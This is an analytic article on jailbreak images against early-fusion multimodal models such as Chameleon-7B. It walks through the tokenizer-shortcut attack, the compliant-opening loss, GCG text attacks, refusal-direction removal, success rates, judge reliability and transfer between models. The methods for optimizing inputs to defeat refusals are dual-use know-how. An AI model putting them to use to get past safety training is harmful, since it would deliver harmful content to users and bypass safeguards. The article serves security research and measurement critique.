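# Jailbreak images against early-fusion multimodal models

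## How models read images as tokens, and why that looked like protection

A jailbreak image is a picture that an attacker has optimized so that an AI model answers a harmful request it would otherwise refuse. Researchers have made such images since 2023 for language models that accept pictures as well as text. The method works because a picture, unlike a sentence, can be changed by very small amounts. Software computes which small change to each pixel makes the harmful answer slightly more likely, applies all the changes at once, and repeats.

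Chameleon, a model that Meta released in 2024, converts each picture into a sequence of symbols from a fixed list instead of taking it in as continuous values. This conversion breaks the calculation that the attacks depend on. In October 2024, Javier Rando, Hannah Korevaar, Erik Brinkman, Ivan Evtimov and Florian Tramèr showed in *Gradient-based Jailbreak Images for Multimodal Fusion Models* that an attacker could get around this obstacle and jailbreak Chameleon with optimized images.

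### Two ways to connect a picture to a language model

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, each with a number in the model's vocabulary. The first layer looks up each number in a table and replaces it with a vector called an embedding. The rest of the model does arithmetic on vectors.

Adapter-based models combine a finished language model with a separate image encoder, often CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with captions. Developers then train a connecting network to turn the encoder's output into vectors of the same kind as word embeddings. In LLaVA, an early open model of this type, the connecting network is a single linear layer. The language model receives the picture as vectors that occupy positions in its input sequence but match no entry in its vocabulary. Every step from pixel to answer is differentiable, so the chain rule gives the derivative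 of any output probability with respect to any pixel. Ordinary training software computes these derivatives, together called the gradient, automatically.

An early-fusion model, as the term is used here, is trained from the start on sequences that mix text and image tokens. (Rando and colleagues write "multimodal fusion model".) An image tokenizer converts each picture into tokens, each with a number in a vocabulary. This design appeals to developers because a single network trained to predict the next token can both read and produce images.

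Chameleon's tokenizer takes a 512-by-512-pixel image, which an encoder network turns into 1,024 vectors, one for every 256 pixels. Vector quantization then replaces each vector with the nearest entry in a codebook, a fixed list of vectors learned in training. *Analyzing the Language of Visual Tokens* (Chan, Corona and colleagues, 2024) gives the codebook's size as 8,192 entries, while Rando and colleagues use 16,384; the difference does not affect what follows. The language model receives only the index of each entry and looks up the 1,024 indices in its own embedding table, as it does with words.

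Bhagwatkar, Rish and colleagues (2026), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Discrete Image Tokenizers*, write the quantization step compactly. If $h_i$ is the encoder's vector at position $i$ and $e_1, \dots, e_K$ are the codebook entries, the token at that position is

$$q_i = \arg\min_{k} \|h_i - e_k\|_2 .$$

This rule divides the space of encoder vectors into cells, one per codebook entry, and every vector in a cell gets the same token. If an attacker changes a pixel slightly, $h_i$ moves slightly. As long as $h_i$ stays inside its cell, $q_i$ and everything the language model computes afterwards stay the same. The derivative of the output with respect to the pixel is therefore zero almost everywhere, and it does not exist at the border between two cells, where the token jumps. Computing the gradient therefore does not show an attacker how to change the image.

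Tokenizing an image loses a lot of detail. Each token is one of 8,192 codebook entries, so it carries 13 bits. The whole image reaches the language model as about 13,300 bits, compared with about 6.3 million in the raw pixels.

### Why attackers want gradients

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model trained to refuse harmful requests to answer one. An attacker with white-box access holds the model's weights and can compute gradients through them; one with black-box access can only send inputs and read the replies. Optimized attacks mostly start from white-box access, and they need a goal that a computer can score. The usual choice is the opening of a compliant reply, something like "Sure, here is". The attacker searches for the input that minimizes

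$$\mathcal{L} = -\log p(\text{target opening} \mid \text{input}),$$

and counts on the model to continue in the same vein once it has begun that way, which it often does.

*Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (Carlini, Nasr and colleagues, 2023) showed that this search is much easier with images than with text. For text, it tested two existing search methods that could alter up to 30 tokens. The better one succeeded at most 8% of the time against Vicuna, a chat model tuned to avoid toxic output. The image attack started from random noise and followed the gradient back to the pixels for at most 500 steps. It succeeded every time on LLaVA and two other adapter-based models, MiniGPT-4 and LLaMA-Adapter. An attack counted as successful if the reply contained a chosen toxic word or phrase. This is a much lower bar than a usable answer to a harmful request, so the 100% rate is not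 directly comparable with the success rates in later jailbreak papers.

Carlini and colleagues attributed the greater success of attacks on images to pixels being close to continuous, unlike text. To check whether the attacks on text failed because of the search methods, they tested those methods on GPT-2, an older and weaker model, using cases where brute force had already found a working input. The better search method still found one in only 11% of cases, or 31% when it could use ten times as many tokens. The search methods were missing inputs that existed, and Carlini and colleagues conjectured that a stronger one would break text-only models too.

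The next month, *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which searches for a string of tokens to append to a harmful request. Inside the model, each token is equivalent to a one-hot vector, which is all zeros except for a one at the token's own number. GCG treats this vector as if it could vary smoothly and uses the gradient of the loss with respect to it to roughly estimate how much each possible replacement would lower the loss. It keeps the most promising replacements at each position and draws a random batch of single-token swaps from them. It then runs the model on each swap to measure the true loss, makes the swap with the lowest loss, and repeats the process.

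GCG elicited harmful behavior from Vicuna in 99 of 100 test cases. AutoPrompt, a similar method, differs mainly in choosing beforehand which position to change in each round. On a stricter test, which required the model to reproduce an exact harmful string, AutoPrompt succeeded 25% of the time and GCG 88%, so a small improvement in the search more than tripled the same model's apparent vulnerability.

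Image attacks on adapter-based models continued to send gradients directly back through the vision encoder. *Universal Adversarial Attack on Aligned Multimodal LLMs* (Rahmatullaev, Druzhinina et al., 2025) used this method to optimize a single image to work across many harmful requests, with success rates of up to 93% on some models.

Tokenized images looked safer because the language model receives them as discrete codes, as it does text, and gradients can't pass back through those codes to the pixels. An attacker could run a search like GCG over the image codes, but each round takes a whole batch of model runs and changes only one token. Changing all 1,024 of Chameleon's image positions would take 1,024 rounds, whereas a single gradient step on an adapter-based model adjusts the entire picture. At most, this reasoning shows that attacks would require a lot of computation, and GCG had already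 shown that slow discrete search can jailbreak a model.

### How much anyone had claimed

Rando and colleagues write that tokenizing with non-differentiable functions "hinders straightforward attacks". They claim only that one method of attack is less convenient, not that early-fusion models resist jailbreak images. Nobody had proved that they do, and it is hard to find anyone who had asserted it in print. As late as February 2026, Bhagwatkar and colleagues called the robustness of discrete image tokenizers unexplored, which overlooks the attack on Chameleon but does suggest how little anyone had measured it.

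The closest earlier claim is about image classifiers. In *Discrete Representations Strengthen Vision Transformer Robustness*, Mao, Jiang and colleagues (2021) fed discrete tokens to vision transformers, a common type of image-recognition network, and argued that such tokens "are invariant under small perturbations". Accuracy improved on most of their seven benchmarks, which include drawings, stylized pictures, and photographs degraded by blur or fog. The accuracy of one mid-sized network that received only discrete tokens rose from 28.6% to 39.1% on sketches, but fell from 16.9% to 14.8% on unaltered photographs that classifiers tend to get wrong.

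None of these benchmarks contains pictures optimized against the network under test, so they are limited evidence about attackers. The invariance holds only inside a cell, and an attacker, unlike fog, can aim for the cell's borders. When Bhagwatkar and colleagues tested this, a classifier built on UniTok, a recent discrete tokenizer, scored 99.2% on clean pictures from a small benchmark and 0.0% after optimized changes of at most 2/255 of the brightness range per pixel. This result postdates the Chameleon paper, so it can't be used to judge what people should have believed in 2024, but it shows that the 2021 finding does not carry over to optimized images.

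### The precedent from 2018

Earlier work on the same problem in image classifiers was a better guide in 2024. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine image-classifier defenses that a leading machine-learning conference had just accepted. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, the paper's term for when a defense leaves the attacker without a useful gradient but doesn't eliminate the images that fool the classifier. The paper's attacks broke six of the seven completely and the other partially.

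Some of these defenses put a non-differentiable step $g$ in front of a classifier $f$, with the property that $g(x)$ stays close to $x$. For these the remedy was the straight-through estimator. The attacker runs the network forward with the real $g$ in place, and on the way back treats $g$ as though it did nothing, with a derivative of one:

$$\nabla_x f(g(x))\big|_{x=\hat{x}} \approx \nabla_x f(x)\big|_{x=g(\hat{x})} .$$

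The result is slightly wrong at every step, but the errors matter little over many steps. A more general version replaces the troublesome layer with any differentiable function that resembles it, but only on the backward pass. Using the replacement on both the forward and backward passes worked far less well in tests, and in one case did not work at all.

The defense closest to vector quantization was thermometer encoding, which turns each pixel value into a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 on a ten-step scale becomes 1111110000. Its designers tested it with an attack designed for discrete inputs, and the classifier kept 50% accuracy. Athalye and colleagues replaced the hard steps with a smooth ramp on the backward pass, and accuracy fell to 0% for changes of the same size. A version that also trained on adversarial examples fell from 80% to 30%, below what that kind of training achieved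 without any encoding. In the original results, adversarial pictures made on a different model had already cut that second version to 67%, a larger drop than the designers' own attack caused with full access to the model. This was a warning sign, because an attack with less access should not do better, and when it does, the full-access attack is probably failing because of a flaw in the attack itself.

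Chameleon differs from these cases in a few ways, most of which favor the attacker. A user who wants to jailbreak a model can submit any picture, even one that looks like static, while the 2018 attacks had to keep their changes too small to notice. Developers also already use the straight-through estimator to train the encoder and codebook of such tokenizers together. However, the index that the tokenizer outputs selects an entry in the language model's own embedding table, which is separate from the codebook, so treating quantization as the identity does not connect the two. Rando and colleagues connect them with a small trained network that they call a tokenizer shortcut.

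### Which current models tokenize images

This matters only for models that quantize images before passing them to the language model. Rando and colleagues described Chameleon as the only open-source family of early-fusion models, though *Emu3* (2024) had appeared the month before. It presents a transformer trained from scratch on discrete tokens for text, images and video. Its successor, from the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, has public weights. According to *Emu3.5* (2025), the model has 34.1 billion parameters, and 131,072 of the 282,926 entries in its vocabulary are image tokens. The Chinese company Meituan released another open model in March 2026. *LongCat-Next* (2026) describes a tokenizer that quantizes each vector, then repeatedly quantizes the remaining error, so that each position in the image has several codes.

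Research on the design has continued through 2026. The *Kelix Technical Report* (2026), from the video company Kuaishou, attributes the weaker image understanding of earlier discrete models to information lost in tokenization, and reports closing the gap. *ARM* (2026) presents a 7-billion-parameter model built on discrete image tokens, and *ReasonUni* (2026) builds on X-Omni, which uses the same codebook for the images it reads and the images it generates. Some of these models start from a trained text model, so they are not strictly early-fusion models, but the quantizer still interrupts the gradient.

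Efforts to improve image understanding may also weaken whatever incidental protection coarse tokens gave. Emu3.5's codebook is sixteen times the size that Chan and colleagues list for Chameleon, and Mao and colleagues had already noted that a larger codebook brings a model closer to a continuous one. With finer cells, a smaller change to the picture should be enough to change a token, although this is an inference from the geometry and these papers did not measure it.

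The label "early fusion" is a poor guide to which models are affected. Meta uses it for Llama 4, which passes images through a vision encoder based on MetaCLIP, a relative of CLIP. Encoders in that family produce continuous vectors. Alibaba likewise advertises "early fusion training on multimodal tokens" for Qwen3.5. But *MoETok* (2026) had to add visual tokens to Qwen3.5-4B's vocabulary before the model could use the paper's tokenizer, which suggests that the model had no image tokenizer of its own and takes in continuous features instead. Meituan's team regards continuous inputs projected into a language model as the prevailing design. The assumption about tokenization never applied to models built that way, because anyone who has the weights can send gradients back to the pixels, as Carlini and colleagues did in 2023.

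## The attack on Chameleon-7B and what its success rates measure

Rando and colleagues replaced Chameleon's quantizer with their tokenizer shortcut while optimizing their images. The rest of the attack follows the method that had already worked on adapter-based models. They tested it on Chameleon-7B, the version with 7 billion parameters.

### From the target opening back to the pixels

The loss is again the negative log-probability of a compliant opening. For an image $x$, a harmful request $r$ and an opening $y_1, \dots, y_H$, it is

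$$\mathcal{L}(x) = -\sum_{j=1}^{H} \log p(y_j \mid x, r, y_1, \dots, y_{j-1}) .$$

Each term shrinks as the model assigns more probability to the next token of the opening. The opening usually restates the request, as in "Sure, here is" followed by whatever the user asked for. Zou and colleagues chose this longer target for GCG because a text suffix optimized only to produce "Sure" can succeed by changing the subject, for example to a request for a joke. They noted that earlier image attacks had often needed only the first token.

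At each step, the attacker updates the image:

$$x_{t+1} = \text{clip}\big(x_t - \alpha \, \text{sign}(\nabla_x \mathcal{L}(x_t))\big) .$$

The sign function keeps only the sign of each derivative, not its size. All 786,432 color values in a 512-by-512 image therefore move up or down by the same small amount $\alpha$, and clipping brings any value outside the valid brightness range back into it. Rando and colleagues did not limit how far the final image could differ from the starting image.

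### Two stand-ins for the quantizer

A simple example shows what the stand-in has to do. Suppose the encoder outputs a single number $h$ and the codebook has only two entries, 0 and 1. At $h = 0.40$, the nearest entry is 0. If the attacker changes the picture so that $h$ rises to 0.45, the nearest entry is still 0, so the language model receives the same input and the gradient is zero.

Now replace the hard choice with a softmax over negative squared distances, which gives each code a weight between zero and one:

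$$w_1 = \frac{e^{-(h-1)^2/T}}{e^{-h^2/T} + e^{-(h-1)^2/T}} .$$

At temperature $T = 0.1$, code 1 has a weight of about 0.12 when $h = 0.40$ and about 0.27 when $h = 0.45$. The language model receives a blend of the two codes' embeddings in these proportions. A small change to the picture now changes the blend, so the attacker can use the gradient to decide how to change the picture.

At a temperature of $T = 0.01$, the weight of code 1 at $h = 0.40$ is about two in a billion, so the curve is nearly as flat there as the real quantizer's. At $T = 1$, the weight rises only from 0.45 to 0.475, and the blend is a nearly equal mix of the two codes that resembles neither.

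Chameleon's shortcuts are learned networks, not this formula. An attacker who has the model can run the real tokenizer on any number of pictures and train a network to imitate the result. Write $h_i$ for the encoder's vector at position $i$, $q_i$ for the token that the real tokenizer would choose, and $E_k$ for the language model's own embedding of token $k$. The embedding shortcut is a network $f$ that goes straight from one to the other:

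$$f(h_i) \approx E_{q_i} .$$

The one-hot shortcut is a network $g$ that outputs a score for every image token. A softmax turns the scores into probabilities, and the language model receives the average embedding under those probabilities:

$$p_i = \text{softmax}\big(g(h_i)/T\big), \qquad \text{input}_i = \sum_k p_{ik} E_k .$$

Once the attacker pushes the image away from the photographs $f$ was trained on, the output of $f$ may not stay near any real token's embedding. The one-hot shortcut can only mix real token embeddings, and when one probability is close to 1, its output is close to the embedding of the token the real tokenizer would have chosen.

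Rando and colleagues give the one-hot vector a width of 16,384, which is probably wrong. *MoMa* (2024), which builds on Chameleon's architecture, gives the codebook half as many entries, 8,192, as do Chan and colleagues. The number doesn't match the full vocabulary either, which *MoMa* puts at 65,536 entries, including the image codes. The figure may be a mistake, or half of the outputs may be unused. Unused outputs should do little harm, because a network that learns to predict real tokens also learns to give the others almost no weight.

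The shortcut replaces the quantizer in both the forward and backward passes. Athalye and colleagues found in 2018 that this worked poorly. Bhagwatkar and colleagues later used a straight-through estimator instead to attack classifiers with discrete tokenizers.

### Success with the shortcut in place and without it

The requests came from a public benchmark that Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues (2024) introduced in *JailbreakBench*. It contains 100 requests for harmful content in ten categories, each with a ready-made affirmative opening to use as a target. Rando and colleagues tested on 80 requests and held out the other 20. For the direct attacks, they optimized a separate image for each request. Two judge models then assessed the replies. (*JailbreakBench* itself supplies one model to judge harmfulness and a smaller one to detect refusals.)

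The table shows the share of the 80 requests that got a reply judged unsafe, with the number of requests in parentheses.

| Attack | Shortcut left in the model | Real tokenizer |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | – | 2.5% (2) |
| Image, embedding shortcut | 70.0% (56) | 0.0% (0) |
| Image, one-hot shortcut | 71.3% (57) | 47.5% (38) |
| Text, GCG | – | 63.8% (51) |

The higher image success rates, 70.0% and 71.3%, were measured on a modified model, because Rando and colleagues left in place the shortcut they had used to optimize each image. With Chameleon's own tokenizer restored, images from the embedding shortcut failed on every request, including the two that had succeeded without an attack. Images from the one-hot shortcut succeeded a third less often, which put them below GCG. GCG needs no shortcut because text never passes through the image tokenizer.

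The toy case suggests why. An attacker who moves $h$ from 0.40 to 0.45 more than doubles the weight of code 1 in the softened model, but the real tokenizer still outputs code 0. The attack changes the real tokens only at positions where the optimization has pushed the vector across the border at 0.5. Images from the embedding shortcut probably do worse because $f$ lets the attacker steer toward inputs that no sequence of tokens can produce. If so, the 70.0% shows that Chameleon's language model is easy to jailbreak with arbitrary vectors, much as adapter-based models are, but is very little evidence of how easily images can jailbreak it.

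Which column matters depends on the attacker. Anyone who can insert a network into Chameleon already controls its weights and code, and could retrain it to stop refusing instead of using a jailbreak image. The more worrying case is an attacker who makes an image on their own copy of the model and sends it to a system that someone else runs with the standard tokenizer. The relevant success rate for direct attacks in that case is 47.5%.

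That is still nineteen times the rate without an attack, so tokenization alone does not keep jailbreak images out. A higher rate is probably possible. If the attacker used the real tokenizer in the forward pass and the shortcut only for the gradient, the attack would optimize the model's actual loss, although the gradients would be less accurate.

### Are images stronger than text?

Rando and colleagues conclude that jailbreak images outperform text jailbreaks optimized for the same objective. For direct attacks, the evidence is 71.3% against 63.8%, or 57 requests against 51. (The 72.5% in the paper's abstract belongs to universal images.)

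The image attack succeeded on only six more of the 80 requests than GCG did. If the two results are treated as independent samples, the difference has a standard error of about 7.4 percentage points. The observed gap of 7.5 points is about one standard error, and chance alone often produces gaps of that size. But both attacks used the same 80 requests, so a better test would look only at the requests where exactly one attack succeeded. If there were six of these and the image attack succeeded on all of them, two equally good attacks would produce a split that uneven about 3% of the time. If there were eight and the image attack succeeded on seven, the figure would be about 7%. The advantage is therefore convincing only if GCG almost never succeeded where the image attack failed.

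A larger problem is that the two rates come from attacks on different targets. The image attack was run on a model with the shortcut in it, and GCG was run on the model as released. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) set two conditions for comparing attack success rates. The rates must estimate quantities that it makes sense to compare, and the measurements must be valid. Their main example is a paper that reported 89% for its own method and 31% for GCG on the same model. There the mismatch was in the number of tries, because the new method had 392 at each request and counted as successful if any of them worked, while GCG had one.

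Using the real tokenizer for both reverses the order, with 38 successes for images and 51 for text. The gap is about 16 points, or 2.1 standard errors by the same rough calculation. The data therefore support the claim that text beats images on the real model somewhat better than the claim that images beat text, though neither result is conclusive.

The claim about compute is better supported. According to the abstract, image attacks need a third of the compute to optimize fifty times as many input tokens. They use 400,000 token operations, a rough measure of computing work, against 1,060,000 for GCG. The ratio is 2.65, rounded up to 3 in the paper. If these figures are for one attempt, each success on the real tokenizer takes about 840,000 operations with one-hot images and 1,660,000 with GCG, so image attacks still need about half the compute per success even after the drop to 47.5%.

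Neither figure includes training the shortcut. An attacker trains it once per model and can reuse it for any number of images, so the training adds a lot of compute per request for a handful of requests and hardly any for thousands. The GCG figure also looks low. Chao and colleagues put a run with GCG's default settings, 500 steps with 512 candidates each, at 256,000 queries and 17 million tokens per request, sixteen times the number for Chameleon. Either Rando and colleagues counted differently or they ran a smaller GCG search than usual. A larger search might have raised GCG's success rate as well as its compute use.

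### What the judges count as success

All of these percentages depend on language models that classify replies as harmful or harmless. Chao and colleagues chose their benchmark's judge, Llama-3-70B, by comparing six candidates with the majority vote of three experts on 300 prompts and responses. Its labels matched the majority vote 90.7% of the time. It wrongly flagged 11.6% of the harmless responses and missed 5.5% of the harmful ones.

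Chouldechova and colleagues give the formula that links such error rates to a reported result. If $\alpha$ is the true success rate, TPR the share of harmful replies that the judge catches, and FPR the share of harmless replies that it wrongly flags, then the expected reported rate is

$$\text{TPR} \cdot \alpha + \text{FPR} \cdot (1 - \alpha) .$$

Correcting for the judge's error rates on the benchmark barely changes the success rates, from 71.3% to about 72% and from 63.8% to 63%. But these error rates can't apply to every kind of reply. A judge that flags 11.6% of harmless replies should have flagged about nine of the 80 replies when there was no attack, but it flagged two.

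Judges seem to make few mistakes on plain refusals and many on replies that start to comply but don't fulfil the request. In *AdvPrefix*, Zhu, Amos and colleagues (2024) hand-labeled 800 replies to GCG attacks and compared their labels with those of three common judges, including the one from *JailbreakBench*. (Ivan Evtimov worked on both this paper and the Chameleon attack.) The judges never counted a direct refusal as a success, but they often counted replies that repeated the target opening and then stopped, or that turned the request into a joke. On Google's Gemma-2, the measured success rate was nearly 40% when the true rate was 10%.

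The objective encourages replies of this kind because the loss depends only on the opening. When Zhu and colleagues pushed the loss lower, direct refusals became rarer, but incomplete and unfaithful replies took their place and the overall failure rate stayed above 80%. Forcing the model to start with the exact target opening, which brings the loss to zero, did not help much either. These results come from other models, so Chameleon may behave differently, but they give reason to expect that the success rates under attack are overstated by more than the rate without an attack is.

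This could also affect the comparison with text. If the judge wrongly flagged 11.6% of harmless replies to GCG but 32% of harmless replies to images, the true success rates would both be about 63%, and the judge's errors would account for the whole advantage of images. There is no direct evidence of such a difference on Chameleon. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend reporting a judge's accuracy separately for each attack method, which would show whether its error rates differ.

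*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) gives a more pessimistic estimate of judge reliability. It compared four other judges with human labels on replies from four text models under attack. On a set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies, the judges did little better than chance. Best-of-N, which tries many random variations of a request, looked like the strongest attack on one model but was the weakest once the paper corrected for false alarms.

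Those figures probably exaggerate the problem for Chameleon. People labeled only replies that an automated judge had flagged as harmful, and they agreed in 1,437 of 6,642 cases. This selection leaves out the easy refusals, which judges usually get right. Best-of-N also tries each request up to 10,000 times, so it has many more chances to produce a false alarm than an attack that submits one finished image. The human labelers were lenient in one respect, counting a reply as harmful if the model tried to comply, even if its instructions would not have worked.

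### How a badly tuned attack can pass for robustness

Rando and colleagues also varied the settings of the one-hot attack, which changed its success rate by far more than the gap between images and text. The attack succeeded on 12.9% of requests at a softmax temperature of 1 and on 71.3% at a temperature of 6.

A higher temperature normally spreads the probabilities more evenly. At temperature 1 the trained network may have been so confident in one token at each position that the softmax output barely changed with the input, as in the toy case at $T = 0.01$, which would leave the attacker with very small gradients. The two temperatures are not directly comparable, because the toy formula divides squared distances and the real shortcut divides a network's scores. The drawback of a higher temperature is that it feeds the language model blends that the real tokenizer never produces. The 71.3%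 matches the result with the shortcut in place, so these tests do not show which temperature works best against Chameleon as released.

The choice of target had a similar effect. The attack succeeded 13.8% of the time when it aimed for the single word "Sure" and 71.3% when it aimed for a contextual target that restates the request. Targeting the first token had often been enough against adapter-based models, so an attacker could reasonably have expected it to work here too.

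A researcher who tried only temperature 1, or only "Sure", would have found a success rate of about 13% and could easily have attributed the 87% failure rate to Chameleon's tokenizer, even though the model was the same when the attack reached 71%. *Q-MLLM* (2025) adds vector quantization to a multimodal model as a defense and treats a stalled attack, in which the loss stops falling, as evidence of robustness.

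Attacks on text are just as sensitive. Zhu and colleagues raised GCG's success on Llama-3 from 16% to 70% by replacing the standard target with openings that suited the model better, and to 80% by also letting the attack write the whole prompt. The standard target begins with "Sure", which was hard to elicit because Llama-3 tends to begin its answers with "Here". In tests by Chao and colleagues, GCG succeeded on 3% of requests to Llama-2, while a random search that started from a hand-tuned prompt succeeded on 90%. GCG's 63.8% on Chameleon could also be understated, because it comes from one target format and a modest search. Better tuning might widen GCG's lead over image attacks on the real tokenizer, and a better shortcut for the image attacks might close it.

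## Whether the images work on other requests and other models

A direct attack needs a new optimization run for every request, and the attacker needs the weights of the model under attack. A universal image would avoid the repeated runs, because the attacker could optimize it on a few requests and reuse it on others. An image that transfers between models would avoid the need for the target's weights, because the attacker could make it on an open model and use it against a private one. Rando and colleagues tested for both properties and found that their images worked on new requests but not on new models.

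### One image for many requests

To make a universal image, the attacker adds up the losses for a set of training requests $R$, each with its own target opening, and follows the gradient of the sum:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{univ}}(x) = \sum_{r \in R} \mathcal{L}_r(x) .$$

Rando and colleagues trained jailbreak images on 1, 10 or 20 requests and tested them on 80 others. They did the same with GCG, which in this setup produces one text string for all requests. The table shows the success rates on the unseen requests, with the number of training requests in parentheses.

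| Attack | 1 training request | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image, embedding shortcut | 31.3% (25) | 72.5% (58) | 72.5% (58) |
| Image, one-hot shortcut | 27.5% (22) | 53.8% (43) | 51.3% (41) |
| Text, GCG | 17.5% (14) | 50.0% (40) | 46.3% (37) |

Training an image on ten requests makes it succeed two to three times as often as training it on one, but training on twenty doesn't raise the success rate further. The small drops in the last column amount to two or three requests and could easily be chance.

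The best universal image did slightly better than 80 separate images tailored to one request each, which reached 70.0% with the same shortcut. It therefore can't depend much on the details of any request, and probably suppresses refusals in general. Rando and colleagues also suppressed refusals directly, by removing the model's refusal direction. This is a direction in the model's internal activations that separates requests it refuses from requests it answers. If $\hat{d}$ is a unit vector along it, the attacker replaces each activation $h$ with

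$$h' = h - (\hat{d} \cdot h)\,\hat{d} .$$

This requires access to the model's internals, and it raised the success rate to 81.3%, or 65 requests. That rate roughly indicates how often Chameleon-7B replies unsafely once it stops refusing. The best universal image came within seven requests of that total.

The shortcut almost certainly stayed in the model for the 72.5% result, although the caption of the results table does not specify this. Direct images of the same kind never worked with the real tokenizer restored, so a universal image is very unlikely to have reached 72.5% without the shortcut. An attacker who can leave a shortcut in the model can also remove its refusal direction, which works better.

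One-hot images can work through the real tokenizer, but direct ones lost a third of their successes when passed through it. If universal images lost the same share, their success rate would fall from 53.8% to about 36%, well below GCG's 50.0%. That figure is an extrapolation, but even without the loss, the rates in the table put one-hot images only three or four requests ahead of text.

### From Chameleon-7B to Chameleon-30B and LLaVA

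Images optimized on Chameleon-7B had a success rate of 0.0% on Chameleon-30B, the larger model in the same family. On LLaVA-1.6, an adapter-based model, their success rate was 10.0%, compared with 8.8% with no attack, a difference of one request out of 80. GCG strings had a much higher success rate on LLaVA, at 41.3%.

The result on Chameleon-30B is almost no evidence against transfer between models for images made with the embedding shortcut. Those images can reach the larger model only through a real tokenizer, and they had already failed on Chameleon-7B, the model they were made for, when passed through one.

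One-hot images are a better test, because nearly half of the direct ones work on Chameleon-7B as released. The most informative test would try only the direct ones on Chameleon-30B. Zero successes in 80 attempts would be compatible with a true success rate of up to about 3.7%, but not with one close to the 47.5% on Chameleon-7B.

Chameleon-30B also refuses 79 of 80 requests (98.8%). If a model is almost certain to refuse, an image could make a compliant answer a thousand times more likely and still fail every time. That effect would appear in the loss but not in the success rate. But Chameleon-7B also gives unsafe replies to only 2.5% of requests when there is no attack, so the refusal rate alone does not show that the larger model is harder to jailbreak. Optimizing images directly on Chameleon-30B would help show whether it is.

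The jailbreak images failed on LLaVA, which has no codebook and processes images through a different encoder. Text attacks easily jailbreak LLaVA, so the images' failure is stronger evidence that they transfer poorly.

### The same failure without a tokenizer

Tokenization can't be the whole reason, because images made for adapter-based models hardly transfer either. Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues attacked and tested more than 40 such models in *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* (2024, presented at ICLR 2025). They optimized universal images against 30 of them, one model at a time. Every image jailbroke the model it was made for, usually within 500 gradient steps, but none worked on the others, even when the two models had the same image encoder or language model.

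Earlier attacks on image classifiers transferred better when attackers optimized against several models at once. Schaeffer and colleagues tried this with three groups of eight models. Each image jailbroke all eight models in its group, even on requests it had not been trained on, but failed on every model outside the group. Attacking eight models took about as many steps as attacking one.

The exceptions were models that were nearly copies of each other. Four models started from identical weights, and three of them then received extra training data. An image made on the model without the extra data raised the others' score for harmful and helpful answers from about 15% to between 40% and 60%, compared with 87.5% on the model it was made on. The effect weakened with further training: when the attacked model had trained for three passes through its data instead of one, the score was about 40%,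 not far above the 30% it had without an attack. An image optimized on eight models closely related to the target transferred almost perfectly, but an attacker rarely has eight models that similar to a private one.

No image transferred between the attacked model and one near-copy, even from the group of eight. The near-copy's connecting network was trained alone before being trained together with the language model, whereas in the attacked model both were trained together from the start. Schaeffer and colleagues took this as a sign that transfer depends on how the connecting network feeds images into the language model.

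They also suggested that images may give the attacker too much freedom. A GCG string of 20 tokens has at most about $10^{100}$ possible values, while a 512-by-512 image has about $10^{2{,}000{,}000}$. With so many possibilities, the optimizer can find a solution that exploits the quirks of one model, or of eight. Chameleon falls in between. It encodes an image as 1,024 tokens, each drawn from 8,192 codes, so it can distinguish about $10^{4{,}000}$ images. That is far fewer than an adapter-based model can distinguish, but far more than the number of GCG strings.

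### Attacks on data and attacks on representations

Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) proposed a more specific explanation in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*. They hypothesized that attacks on the input data can transfer between models because models trained on similar data learn to respond to it in similar ways. They expected attacks on a model's internal representation of the input to transfer only if the two models' representations happen to be aligned.

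They start with two networks that give identical outputs. The first computes a representation $\phi(x)$ of the input and takes its dot product with a weight vector $w$:

$$f(x) = w \cdot \phi(x) .$$

The second uses the same representation transformed by an invertible matrix $Q$, and adjusts its weights to compensate:

$$\tilde{\phi}(x) = Q^{-1}\phi(x), \qquad \tilde{w} = Q^{T}w .$$

The two transformations cancel, so $\tilde{f}(x) = f(x)$ for every input. If an attacker changes the input to $x + \delta$, both networks respond identically and the attack transfers perfectly. Suppose instead that the attacker adds $\delta$ to the representation. The first network's output changes by $w \cdot \delta$, but the second's changes by

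$$\tilde{w} \cdot \delta = w \cdot (Q\delta) .$$

In two dimensions, if $w = (1, 0)$, $\delta = (1, 0)$ and $Q$ is a rotation by 90 degrees, the attack changes the first network's output by 1. For the second network, $Q\delta = (0, 1)$, so the output doesn't change, even though both networks give the same output on every ordinary input.

For a random rotation in $H$ dimensions, the transferred effect is equally likely to help or hurt the attacker, and its average size is about $\sqrt{2/(\pi H)}$ of the original. At $H = 4{,}096$, a common width for a 7-billion-parameter model, that is 1.2%. Real networks differ by more than a rotation, as Gupta and colleagues acknowledge, so this calculation shows how transfer can fail but does not predict a transfer rate.

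Their experiments fit the idea fairly well. Soft prompts are sequences of freely chosen vectors placed in front of a request, where word embeddings would go. Soft prompts optimized to jailbreak one language model almost never worked on an independently developed one, but they did work across 13 versions of a single Llama model that had received different additional training and still had very similar internal representations. GCG strings, which are ordinary text, transferred between adapter-based models with success rates from 0% to 100%.

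On this account, an image given to an adapter-based model acts like a soft prompt. Each model's connecting network turns the image into vectors in its own way. When Gupta and colleagues skipped that network and optimized its output vectors directly, the attacks did transfer.

### Does this explain Chameleon?

Gupta and colleagues did not test early-fusion models. They suggest that images failed to transfer between the two Chameleon models because the models represent images too differently. This is hard to reconcile with their own argument, because Chameleon learned from sequences of image tokens just as it learned from text, so those tokens are data for its language model. In the two-network example, an attack on data transfers no matter how different the representations are.

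The type of shortcut may resolve part of the conflict, though this is an inference that neither paper tested. An attack through the embedding shortcut is very similar to a soft prompt, because its vectors need not match any token. The hypothesis correctly predicts that such an attack should not transfer. But when an image from the one-hot shortcut succeeds through the real tokenizer, the language model receives only a list of 1,024 ordinary tokens. If both Chameleon models use the same tokenizer, as models in one family usually do, the larger one receives the same list. That makes the image an attack on shared data, like a GCG string, so it should have at least some chance of transferring.

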